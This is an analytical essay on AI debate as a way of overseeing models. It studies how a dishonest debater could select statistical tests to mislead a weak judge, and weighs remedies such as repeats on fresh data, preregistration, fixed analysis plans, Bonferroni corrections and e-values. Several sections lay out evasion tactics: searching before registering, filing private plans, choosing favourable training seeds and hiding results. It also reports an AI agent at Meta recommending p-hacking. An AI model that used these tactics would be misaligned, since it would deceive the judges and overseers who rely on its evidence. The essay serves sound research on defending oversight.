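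Another reply is to repeat the opponent's test on fresh data, which neither debater could see or predict when the specification was fixed. The dishonest debater in version A had 20 chances to be lucky, but has only one in the repeat. If the repeat is not significant, the judge's confidence falls from 61% to 25%. If it is significant, confidence rises to 96%, but this happens only 5% of the time when the claim is false. With a larger repeat of about 1,750 questions per copy, which gives 95% power, a non-significant result lowers confidence to about 8%.

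Repeating the test also takes little work. In version A, a debater that stops at its first significant result, or after running every test on the menu, runs about 13 tests on average, while its opponent needs only one to show that the result was luck. In this case, lying is harder than refuting the lie. But repeating a confounded comparison does not reveal the confound. The judge also has to see every repeat. Otherwise, the dishonest debater in version B could repeat an honest test in private until it missed the effect, which would take about five attempts.

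The honest debater can also run the same search on data that contain no effect. It can create such data by randomly shuffling the existing answers between the two copies in each comparison, which removes any real difference between the copies. The debater then applies all 20 specifications, notes the smallest p-value, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. In the running example, the smallest p-value would be 0.04 or less in 56% of the shuffled data sets, which shows the judge that the search would often produce a result this good even when there is no effect.

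An honest debater in version B that had searched the whole menu would pass the same check. Its smallest p-value would typically be about 0.00001, and a search of shuffled data would find one that small only about twice in 10,000 attempts. If the specifications share data, shuffling each answer once and reusing the result in every analysis that needs it preserves the overlap and keeps the comparison fair.

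Shuffling also removes differences due to confounding, so this check cannot show that an effect came from extra training rather than from the documents. The check also depends on knowing how many tests the debater tried. If the debater ran only the test it had named in advance, the right comparison is with a single test on shuffled data, which gives a p-value of 0.04 or less 4% of the time. A dishonest opponent could overstate the number of tests tried to make a sound result look like chance.

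### When competing advocates reveal the truth

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a similar problem in court. Each side in a civil case pays to produce statistical evidence, and the jury sees a selected part of it. The jury starts out biased and naively treats this evidence as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

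In the running example, the two debaters' selections cancel out if the judge ignores significance and takes the midpoint between their estimates. In version A, the most favourable of 20 estimates shows a fall in the error rate of about 3.3 percentage points on average, and the least favourable shows a rise of the same size. The midpoint is zero, which is correct. In version B, the two estimates are falls of about 7.5 points and 1 point, and the midpoint of 4.3 is also correct. The exchange was nearly worthless when the judge saw only which tests were significant, but a judge who compares estimates can learn from it.

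This works only if both sides search equally hard. If the dishonest debater in version A shows the best of 20 estimates and its opponent shows the only one it ran, the midpoint averages a fall of 1.7 points. If the opponent instead shows the best of five, the midpoint still averages a false fall of about 0.6 points. A confounded test also biases the midpoint, unless the opponent happens to have one that is equally biased in the other direction.

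Even a fair contest loses some information. If estimates are normally distributed, the midpoint between the best and worst of 20 is only about as precise as the average of seven. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each party's most favourable evidence with an idealised neutral court that uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the neutral court has no side to favour, and neither system was always better.

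Other economists have studied when competition makes persuaders more informative to a fully rational judge. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition makes them less informative. Two companies sell competing drugs, and each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy that drug only if they think it has more than a 50% chance of working well. Each company decides whether to let customers find out if its own drug works for them.

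| | Share of customers for company 1 | Share for company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Only company 2 reveals | 40% | 20% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Both companies would do better if both revealed their information, but each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leaves customers with no information. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would gain by doing so, and full disclosure would be a stable outcome.

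The general condition is that each persuader, acting alone, can produce any more informative result that the group could have produced together. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition then never leaves the audience with strictly less information than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. If the condition fails, competition will leave the audience with strictly less information under some set of preferences. For debate, this means that an opponent needs access to the same models, data and computing power as the debater it is answering. The condition fails when only one debater can run the relevant experiment, just as it does when only a drug's maker can test it.

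Unlike the drug market, debate is also zero-sum, which makes competition more powerful. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could get 60% of defendants convicted when only 30% were guilty. If the defence lawyer could order an investigation that reveals the truth, the prosecutor could no longer count on a conviction rate above 30%. The prosecutor could order the same investigation, so the defence could not push the rate below 30%. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that in most games of this kind the truth comes out in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its plan alone. With two possible answers, this holds whenever the persuaders care at all about what the judge believes.

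Their result can fail if each side has only a few experiments available, and competition may then reduce what the judge learns. But a version of it still holds if each side has just one basic experiment and can repeat it as often as it likes. So a debater who can run a single imperfect test on unlimited new questions is closer to meeting the theory's conditions than one who has several tests but can't collect more data.

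In a laboratory experiment, competing persuaders revealed less information than the theory predicts. Wu and Ye (2021), in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single persuader with two competing ones who revealed information in turn. The competing persuaders revealed more in total and the receivers earned more, but the receivers did not end up fully informed.

A debate with selected tests violates several of these models' assumptions. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that everyone sees every result, that persuaders have no private information when they choose experiments, and that experiments require no resources. A debater that searches in secret gains private information and can withhold results. Ravindran and Cui find that limited private information does little harm, but their persuaders still cannot hide a result. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that persuaders move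 simultaneously. If they take turns, as debaters usually do, one may withhold useful evidence because revealing it would provoke the other into revealing more. Finally, they assume that nobody can drown out information with useless messages, which is doubtful when the judge is weak.

### Whether the judge can weigh the answer

Competition is less reliable if the judge makes mistakes. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, modelled a trial in which both sides have the same evidence and offer rival statistical explanations of it. If the court can always tell which explanation fits better, both sides have to offer the best one, because the other side could beat anything else. If the court sometimes gets this wrong, each side slants its explanation in its own favour.

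In their worked example, the best estimate of the damages is 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant 0.253, and the court awards 0.362 on average. The award is slightly higher than the best estimate, a bias that favours the plaintiff, whose explanation is more extreme and fits the evidence less well. The plaintiff does best with an explanation in which the evidence varies a lot by chance and therefore proves little. Better judgement or more evidence shrinks the bias. A debater rewarded only for winning has less reason than a plaintiff to exaggerate the size of an effect, but the same reason to call unfavourable evidence uninformative.

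Human judges respond to things other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The debaters could select and interpret facts from the story but not invent any. In most debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: repeatedly returning to its opening facts, committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or arguing at greater length. Across the four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

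No single style had a statistically significant effect, so the study does not show which styles to worry about. Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. Because of this selection, the study is better evidence that such tactics can work than of how often they would.

Only 30% of the participants correctly identified the side that used the manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Judges were right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This gap is worrying for an honest debater that has to respond to a selected test. But each of the four stories always had the same speaking order, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier.

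Liu and colleagues also asked participants to explain their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges to such evidence might help, but the researchers did not test this, and careful judges may be more likely to mention it.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one copy of a strong model solve programming or logic problems and another copy criticise the answers. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct. The judge was scored with equal weight on correct and incorrect answers. In three of five pairings of models, its score was 14 to 16 percentage points higher when it heard from both copies than when it heard only from the one that had produced the answer. In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference.

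The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure, whose parts added up to a requested total. The judge had approved the program when it heard no critic. The critic objected that a tree with three nodes must total at least 5, but the program would accept a requested total of 3. After seeing this objection, the judge worked through the small case and changed its verdict.

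In one of the failures, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, invented a special rule for zero that was not in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection. Elasky and colleagues also measured the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, that share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. In the three successful pairings, it was above 90% with a critic.

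An objection that a test was selected may be harder to use than a counterexample to a program. One counterexample proves the program wrong, but showing that a debater chose the best of 20 tests does not prove that the documents have no effect. Objections to the design of a test are closer to the programming cases. If the opponent says that one copy of the model trained for longer, the judge can check this in the training records.

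The critic in these experiments could also agree with the answer, so an objection was itself a sign that something might be wrong. A debater with an assigned side will object whether the test is good or bad, so the judge has to rely entirely on the content of the objection. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will be able to expose confounded experiments, but they have tested only code and logic problems.

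### Room for the answer

A critic may need only one message to make a good objection. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where the critic helped, judges who saw only its first message agreed with those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. But in a third of the wrong verdicts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond to the judge's reasoning.

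Debates usually stay short by following one line of argument. Irving and colleagues say that a debater need only expose one flaw in its opponent's case, but they recognise that this works poorly when the case combines several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This would suit the table of 20 results well, because the opponent could dispute a single row instead of arguing about every test.

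The number of tests each side can show also matters. If each can show only one, both dishonest debaters can usually find the result they need. If each can show three, the dishonest debater in version A could find three significant results only 8% of the time, whereas an honest debater in version B almost always could. With no limit, each side would show every result that helped it, so together they would reveal the whole menu. Allowing more tests does not help, however, if the debater has searched many more specifications than the judge realises.

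The opposing debater may be limited more by computing power than by words. If the dishonest debater searched before the debate and the opponent can run only one experiment, the best choice depends on how the misleading result was produced. If it was a significant result that arose by chance, as in version A, a repeat on fresh data will fail to confirm it 95% of the time. If it was a non-significant result selected from the menu in version B, a repeat will find the real effect 80% of the time. But if the selected test had only 10% power, a repeat would miss the effect again 90% of the time. The honest debater would then have to run a stronger test and convince the judge that the change of design was fair.

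## Preregistration by the debaters

Preregistration aims to prevent debaters from selecting results. Once a judge has seen a selected result, the opposing debater needs time, computing power and an attentive judge to counter it. A debater preregisters a test by committing to a hypothesis and a specification, on a dated record, before it can see the relevant data. The liar in the image experiment had to name its digit but could still choose which pixels to show. A debater that preregisters also gives up the ability to choose its evidence after seeing the results.

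### What a debater would commit to

In the running example, a complete commitment would cover:

- the hypothesis that adding these documents to the training data lowers the model's rate of false answers
- the specification, including the exact model, the number of documents, the source and number of questions, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test
- the verdict rule, such as "supported if the one-sided p-value is at or below 0.05"
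- the reading of a null result, meaning what the judge should conclude if the test is not significant

Details matter in a preregistration because small changes to an experiment can alter its result. Vaccaro has drafted a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents, in which researchers record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, and the limits on retries and running time. They also record the date they used the model, since a provider may change a model without renaming it.

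How the judge interprets a null result matters most in version B, where the dishonest debater wants a test that misses a real effect. The debaters could agree that a result counts against the claim only if its 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of four percentage points. A test with 20 questions per copy could rarely do that, so the judge would treat the claim as undecided and the dishonest debater would gain little by choosing a weak test.

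The debater should commit to a plan after the leaf claim is settled and before anyone collects the data, and both the judge and the opponent should receive the plan. An opponent that sees the design early can object to it before anyone knows which side the result will favour. If debaters could file plans privately, the dishonest debater in version A could register a plan for each of the 20 specifications, run them all and reveal only a plan that worked. It would succeed 64% of the time, the same rate as in an ordinary search, but its plan would have a genuine date. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that public registries discourage this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a delay. In a debate, the judge could refuse any plan that was not in the transcript from the start.

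### When the plan does not fit the data

An honest debater may discover a problem it did not foresee, such as a model that gives unreadable answers to a fifth of the questions or gets nearly all of them right. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) argues that researchers usually cannot anticipate every contingency and describe the best response to each. It mentions one project whose researchers later registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to study new outcomes in follow-up papers.

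A debater can prepare for some surprises by stating in advance what it will do if they occur. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder questions from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Similarly, *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) finds that two sets of guidelines for clinical trials imply that any choice depending on the data should follow a fixed rule. A debater that wrote "we will exclude ambiguous questions" could still choose which questions to count as ambiguous. It would have much less freedom if it named the scoring model and the score below which it would drop a question.

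If something still goes wrong, the debater can report both the planned analysis and a revised one, as in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*. The judge should start from the planned result and ask why the debater changed the analysis. A revision that turns a loss into a win deserves more suspicion than one that leaves the verdict unchanged.

A plan can also keep the number of extra analyses manageable. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) compares a study in which 240 of 250 checks support the main finding with a study in which only one of two does. The first looks more convincing, but an expert would need a long time to decide whether the ten checks that don't support the finding were reasonable. With two checks, the expert can closely examine the one that doesn't. A weak judge in a short debate has even more reason to prefer a few well-chosen checks.

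### What a commitment blocks and what it leaves

A debater that has committed to one specification can no longer pick the best of 20 results, drop an inconvenient group of questions or collect data until the result is significant. The commitment also prevents the problem of forking paths, because a detailed enough plan settles in advance what the debater would have done with different data.

But a debater can preregister a bad test as easily as a good one. If the verdict depends only on whether the test is significant, the dishonest debater's chances of winning are:

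| Version and method | Without preregistration | With preregistration and fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| A: search the menu for a significant result | 64% | 5% |
| A: give one copy extra training | 80% | 80% |
| B: search the menu for a non-significant result | 99% | 20% |
| B: use a test with 10% power | 90% | 90% |

Preregistration removes the benefit of searching for a favorable result, but it doesn't fix the confounded comparison or the weak test, so the debaters still have to argue about the design. It could even make both more persuasive if the judge treats the existence of a plan as a sign of quality.

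### Why commitment helps when interests conflict

Kasy and Spiess (2024) argue in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* that a researcher who only wanted to learn the truth would have no reason to commit to an analysis plan in advance. They argue that plans are useful when the analyst and the decision-maker want different things. The analyst might be a drug company that always wants approval, and the decision-maker a regulator who wants to approve only drugs that work. A debater and a judge have the same conflict.

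In their model, the analyst can hide results but cannot falsify them. The decision-maker doesn't know which results the analyst has. If she did, she could demand all of them and rule against the analyst whenever one was missing. But an experiment might have failed or never taken place, so the analyst has a plausible excuse for not reporting its result.

Their main example has two experimental sites, each giving an independent estimate of the same effect. The analyst has a 90% chance of obtaining an estimate from site 1 and a 50% chance of obtaining one from site 2. The decision-maker wants to test at the 5% level whether the effect is positive. Four rules for doing so give these results, where a real effect is twice the standard error of each estimate:

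| Decision-maker's rule | Chance of accepting a false effect | Chance of detecting a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treat whatever the analyst reports as the full data | 7% | 73% |
| Require significant combined results from both sites | 2% | 40% |
| Look only at site 1 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the analyst say beforehand which sites it has, then require all of them | 5% | 72% |

With a plan, the decision-maker detects real effects almost as often as under the trusting rule, without the extra false positives. The plan's advantage grows with the number of results. Kasy and Spiess find that with ten sites instead of two, the trusting rule accepts a false effect nearly half the time.

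A preregistered plan lets the decision-maker use the analyst's expertise. Without a plan, she can't use it at all, because an analyst who speaks after seeing the data will describe whichever results look best as the relevant ones. For hypothesis tests, the best arrangement is to let the analyst choose any valid test before seeing the data, and then to assume the worst about any result the analyst doesn't report.

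A debater in version B could register all 20 specifications and the rule that the claim stands if at least eight are significant. If it then reported seven significant results and left out five others, the judge would count those five as non-significant and reject the claim. The judge would count missing results as significant for a debater that denies the effect, so neither side would gain by hiding a result.

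An AI debater could easily violate an assumption of Kasy and Spiess's model. The model lets the analyst have private information about whether the effect is real and how large it is, but not about how chance will affect the results. If the analyst already knows which site got a favorable result by chance, they can commit to that site, and the guarantee against false positives fails.

### Searching first and registering afterwards

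In version A, suppose the dishonest debater has privately searched the menu on data it holds. It writes a plan for a specification that gave a p-value of 0.04, has the plan dated, and then presents the test as if running it for the first time. The judge sees a plan followed by a significant result and assigns a likelihood ratio of 16, although a result found by searching the whole menu warrants a ratio of only about 1.6.

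If the judge requires fresh data, the debater can still search the old data and register the winning specification, but the new test has only a 5% chance of being significant. In version B, an honest debater that did the same would have an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio therefore returns to 16, and the judge doesn't need to know how many specifications the debater tried beforehand.

A debater can also learn the result in advance if it can simulate the experiment exactly or ask the same model the same questions. Neither a date on the plan nor a log of the official test would show that it had done so.

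Drawing the test data after the debater commits gives only partial protection if the debater has already seen the pool they come from. Suppose each copy of the model has a pool of 2,000 questions, and the judge draws 1,000 of them after the debater commits. A debater that has already run every specification on the whole pool can register the one with the best overall result. In version A, the official test would then be significant about 34% of the time. With pools of 20,000 questions, the figure would be about 11%, because knowing the results on a larger pool reveals less about the sample.

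New questions may not be enough if the trained models already exist. Training involves chance, so two copies can differ in accuracy even when the documents have no effect. Suppose chance in training gives the copies' true error rates a standard deviation of one percentage point. A debater that has measured 20 pairs of copies very accurately can choose the pair whose difference most favours its claim. Because those two copies really do differ, a test with 1,000 new questions per copy would find a significant difference about 44% of the time, compared with about 10% for a newly trained pair. The rate for a new pair would still exceed 5% because the test does not account for chance in training. To account for it, the debaters would have to train several pairs.

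The kind of fresh evidence needed therefore depends on which part of the result could be due to chance. New questions are enough to test a claim about two particular copies of a model, but testing a claim about what the documents do to models in general requires somebody to train new models after the debater commits, using random seeds that the debater could not have tried.

### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

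Thomas and colleagues propose a strict version of this safeguard for research that uses language models. They worry that a researcher could ask a model to label data and keep changing the prompt or settings until the labels support the desired conclusion. Anyone can query an existing model before registering, so an ordinary preregistration is weak evidence that the researcher didn't do this. Under their proposal, the researcher refines the method on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

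They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. The reviews predated widely available chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The imaginary researcher wanted to claim that a treatment between the two days had reduced people's intake, but there had been no treatment. In the full data set, the second day had fewer calories half the time.

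The experiment covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations, or combinations of prompts and settings. Some configurations hinted at the desired answer, some added worked examples, and others changed the randomness of the output or presented ten items at once. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful hack if it produced a false finding above a fixed threshold. They then checked whether it would have worked on the next model to be released:

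| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Desired false finding | AI wrote some of the reviews | The second day was usually lower in calories |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% labelled as AI | Second day lower in 53% of pairs |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

A cleverer adversary might register the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. With either strategy, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when each company's models were analyzed separately, although some of these comparisons involved very few hacks.

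Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model to appear was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the model released just before registration failed on Grok 4.20.

Five combinations of task and configuration gave false findings on Grok 4.20, and only one of them had also worked on the previous model, so the new model was not simply harder to hack. Four of the six models released after registration could be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who waited for a newer model without preregistering could have searched again and found a false result to report.

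The results on food diaries are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the 53% threshold was loose. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this threshold to pick up small shifts, and they note that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59. Only two of the 184 valid diary results reached 59%. Across all models and configurations, 24% of the results crossed the lower threshold, and a configuration that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time. Past success therefore barely predicted future success, which is to be expected if many of these hacks were small chance fluctuations. Running the same configuration on new diaries might have exposed them just as well as waiting for a new model.

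The peer reviews give better evidence of hacks that exploit something lasting. About 12% of all peer review results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a success. Some configurations probably did push several models towards the same mistake, and a dishonest debater would want to find those configurations.

### What the remaining quarter means for a debater

Blocking three quarters of hacks would greatly improve ordinary research, but a debater needs only one hack that survives. Suppose a debater with a false claim finds a configuration that works on current models and preregisters it. If the configuration has a 27% chance of working on the next model, and an honest test of a true claim has 80% power, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of about 3. A judge who started at even odds should then be 75% confident in the claim, rather than the 94% that an ordinary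 significant result would justify. If a better strategy raised the debater's chance to 40%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the judge's confidence to 67%.

The debater's chances also rise quickly if it can register several configurations and show only one that works. If each has an independent 27% chance of success, at least one will succeed 47% of the time with two configurations and 79% of the time with five. The judge must therefore limit how many configurations the debater can register or see the results of them all.

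A trained debater might do better than these figures. Its reward would favour configurations that carry over to new models, and it could search far more than 11 of them. But a stricter threshold would probably have stopped many of the small shifts in the experiment, so the 27% is not the success rate of a properly designed 5% test.

The method requires waiting for a new model. Among the models in the study, someone who registered on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next release, with a median of 10.3 days. That may be acceptable for an important scientific question but not for the many debates needed to train a model. If the leaf claim concerns one model, a test on its successor would address a related but different claim. The successor could also lack an effect that was real in the earlier model. Thomas and colleagues found no sign of this problem when they resampled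 the diaries to create a real difference. The next model detected it about as often as the same model did on another sample. But that difference was in the diaries, which every model read, rather than in how the models behaved.

The debater must also define which models are eligible precisely enough for someone else to apply the rule. Otherwise it could decide after a release whether the model was good enough to count, which would give it a new way to select evidence. Thomas and colleagues fixed their criteria beforehand, including a rule for skipping models that gave too many unusable answers.

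### Disclosing the search

Vaccaro's template takes a different approach to the problem of searching first by having researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. Researchers would also confirm that they had not started collecting data for the main test.

Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many a researcher can try. She compares them to meta-analyses, where researchers can reanalyse existing studies as often as they like but now commonly register their plans.

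The comparison works for researchers who mostly want to follow the rules. A dishonest debater has an incentive to report one pilot when it ran 20. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. In a debate, that risk depends on whether the judge can inspect the computer the debater used for its earlier work.

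Disclosure is much less important when the data are fresh. In version A, a debater has a 5% chance of a false positive on a fresh test whether it reports its 20 pilots truthfully or hides them. Disclosure still helps an honest debater, which can explain that it tried several prompts to make sure the model understood the questions. It also matters a lot when fresh data are unavailable, as with historical records, because the judge then has to estimate how much the debater searched.

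Vaccaro also suggests registering a whole set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. This prevents a debater from testing six models, reporting only the three that worked, and calling them a robustness check. The debater still chooses the set, so the opponent would need a chance to challenge it before the tests begin.

### What happened when researchers preregistered

Psychologists have a strong form of preregistration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides before the results exist whether to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

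Honest testing could hardly produce the higher figure, because even if every hypothesis were true and every test had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. The lower figure would be unsurprising if about half of the hypotheses were true. But the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from p-hacking, because ordinary journals may have rejected studies with negative results, or researchers may never have submitted them. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduced publication bias, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, which would lower the share of positive results even if they analysed the data in the same way.

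Researchers can publish a registered report whatever they find, so they have less to gain from a positive result. But a debater that preregisters still loses if the test goes against it, so it still has an incentive to get around its plan.

Weaker forms of preregistration have a less impressive record. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking, but they did find signs of less p-hacking when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan.

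Part of the evidence comes from results just above and below the threshold for significance. If researchers adjust their analyses to reach significance, too many results should fall just above the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues found in a 2022 working paper that trials with and without preregistration did not differ meaningfully in this respect. Among preregistered trials, however, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower if the researchers had filed a full plan. Publication bias also appeared weaker in trials with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there was not.

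Researchers may register a trial by stating only that it will take place and naming its main outcomes, which leaves most choices about the analysis open. Brodeur and colleagues also defined preregistration broadly, counting any trial registered before its end date, by which time the researchers might have seen some data. Only 29 of the 314 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began.

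Researchers were not randomly assigned to write plans, so the comparison can't show that the plans caused the improvement. Careful researchers may be more likely both to write a plan and to avoid p-hacking. Preregistration was also more common in the top journals and among larger teams. The comparison adjusted for several such differences but could not adjust for researchers' honesty or care. Economists' randomised trials also showed relatively little p-hacking to begin with, so preregistration could not reduce it by much, whereas debaters rewarded only for winning may p-hack much more.

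A plan also has little effect if its author can ignore it without anyone noticing. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Franco and colleagues that compared published survey experiments with their original questionnaires. About 40% of the studies did not report every experimental condition, and about 70% did not report every outcome, which readers could not have known from the published papers alone. Some omissions may have been harmless, since a questionnaire can include questions that were never meant to test the main hypothesis, and the percentages do not distinguish these from selective reporting. A debate judge can compare the plan with the results directly, but this reveals omissions only if the plan is specific enough.

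## Fixed analysis plans and limits on searching

Preregistration lets the debater choose the test, whereas under a fixed analysis plan the people who design the debate write the specification and the verdict rule. In the running example, the plan could require both copies of the model to train for the same length of time and each to answer at least 1,000 questions drawn from the topics users ask about. This would exclude the confounded comparison and the weak test with 20 questions per copy, both of which preregistration allows.

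Designers cannot foresee every leaf claim, so a fixed analysis plan will fit some disputes badly. They could instead let debaters search a little and, to compensate, demand stronger evidence or limit the questions debaters can put to the data.

### The plan for a drug trial

Drug companies run many of the trials that decide whether they can sell a drug, so they have a debater's incentive to select. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline for companies seeking approval in Europe, Japan and the United States, deals with this by controlling when the company makes its choices. The company still writes the plan, but under rules written by others:

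1. Before the trial begins, the company writes a protocol that names the main outcome, usually just one, and the principal features of the analysis.
2. When the data are in, statisticians inspect them without knowing which patients had which treatment. They can still settle exclusions, outliers and transformations.
3. They finalise the analysis plan and record the date.
4. They find out who had which treatment, record that date too, and run the analysis.

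Only analyses that the protocol or its amendments envisaged count as confirmatory.

The blind review in the second step would be useful in a debate. In the running example, a neutral program could mix the two copies' answers and remove the labels. If a fifth of the answers were unreadable, the debaters could agree on how to score them without knowing which copy would benefit. This would work only if the answers didn't reveal which copy wrote them. ICH asks for special care when the data might show the effects of treatment, and an AI debater might well recognise text from a model trained on particular documents.

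Under the guideline, a company can safely drop patients who failed an entry requirement only if it measured the requirement before assigning treatments, can detect failures objectively, checks every patient equally and drops everyone who failed. If the company didn't plan how to handle outliers, it should report the analysis both with and without them.

One of its warnings applies to version B. Including every patient, even those who didn't follow the treatment, tends to shrink the measured effect. That is cautious when a company claims its drug is better, but not when it claims two drugs are equivalent. Similarly, a rule that blurs the difference between the two copies makes it harder for a debater to show that the documents help, and easier for an opponent to deny it. A fixed plan therefore needs a separate standard for concluding that there is no effect.

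Experience with an AI agent at Meta suggests that such rules are needed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The paper does not say how often this happened. Meta now audits sessions for requests and proposals to p-hack. Under the audit, staff can explore freely when looking for a fault, but launch decisions must rely on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

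### Charging for extra tests

The simplest way to correct for searching is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This limit holds even if the tests share data.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. The calculation uses the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate:

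- At a one-sided threshold of 5%, an estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero.
- For 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.842 standard errors above that, or 2.487 in total.
- At a threshold of 0.0025, the estimate must be at least 2.807 standard errors above zero. The true effect is now 0.320 short of this, and chance makes up the difference only 37% of the time.
- To restore 80% power, the true effect must be 2.807 + 0.842 = 3.649 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this takes (3.649 ÷ 2.487)², or about 2.15, times as much data.

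In the running example, each copy would have to answer about 2,150 questions instead of 1,000. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of possible analyses, so correcting for all 2,430 specifications in Vaccaro's anchoring experiment would take only about four times the original data.

The correction barely affects a debater who runs all 20 independent tests in version B, because at least one will almost certainly pass the stricter threshold. It hurts a debater who runs only one test but must meet the threshold for 20. The rules should therefore set the threshold by the number of tests a debater declares beforehand, and refuse to count any others.

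### Evidence that accumulates over several experiments

The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is awkward if each result suggests the next experiment. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from an experiment's data, and large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most one time in 20. A judge who accepts a claim only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

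The likelihood ratios in the running example are e-values. A significant result scores 16 and a non-significant one scores 0.21, so if the documents do nothing, the average is

0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1

The judge combines experiments by multiplying their e-values. Suppose the product so far is E and the next experiment uses fresh data. If the null hypothesis is true, the next e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, so the new product averages at most E. The product starts at 1, so its average never rises above 1. This holds even if the debater chooses each experiment after seeing the previous results and stops whenever it likes.

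A single significant result, worth 16, is no longer enough. Two significant results give a product of 256, or about 54 if there is also one non-significant result. The product reaches 20 within three experiments 90% of the time in version B and less than 1% of the time in version A.

The guarantee fails if the debater can leave out unfavourable results. An omitted experiment counts as 1 instead of 0.21, so in version A the average contribution of each experiment becomes

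0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.75

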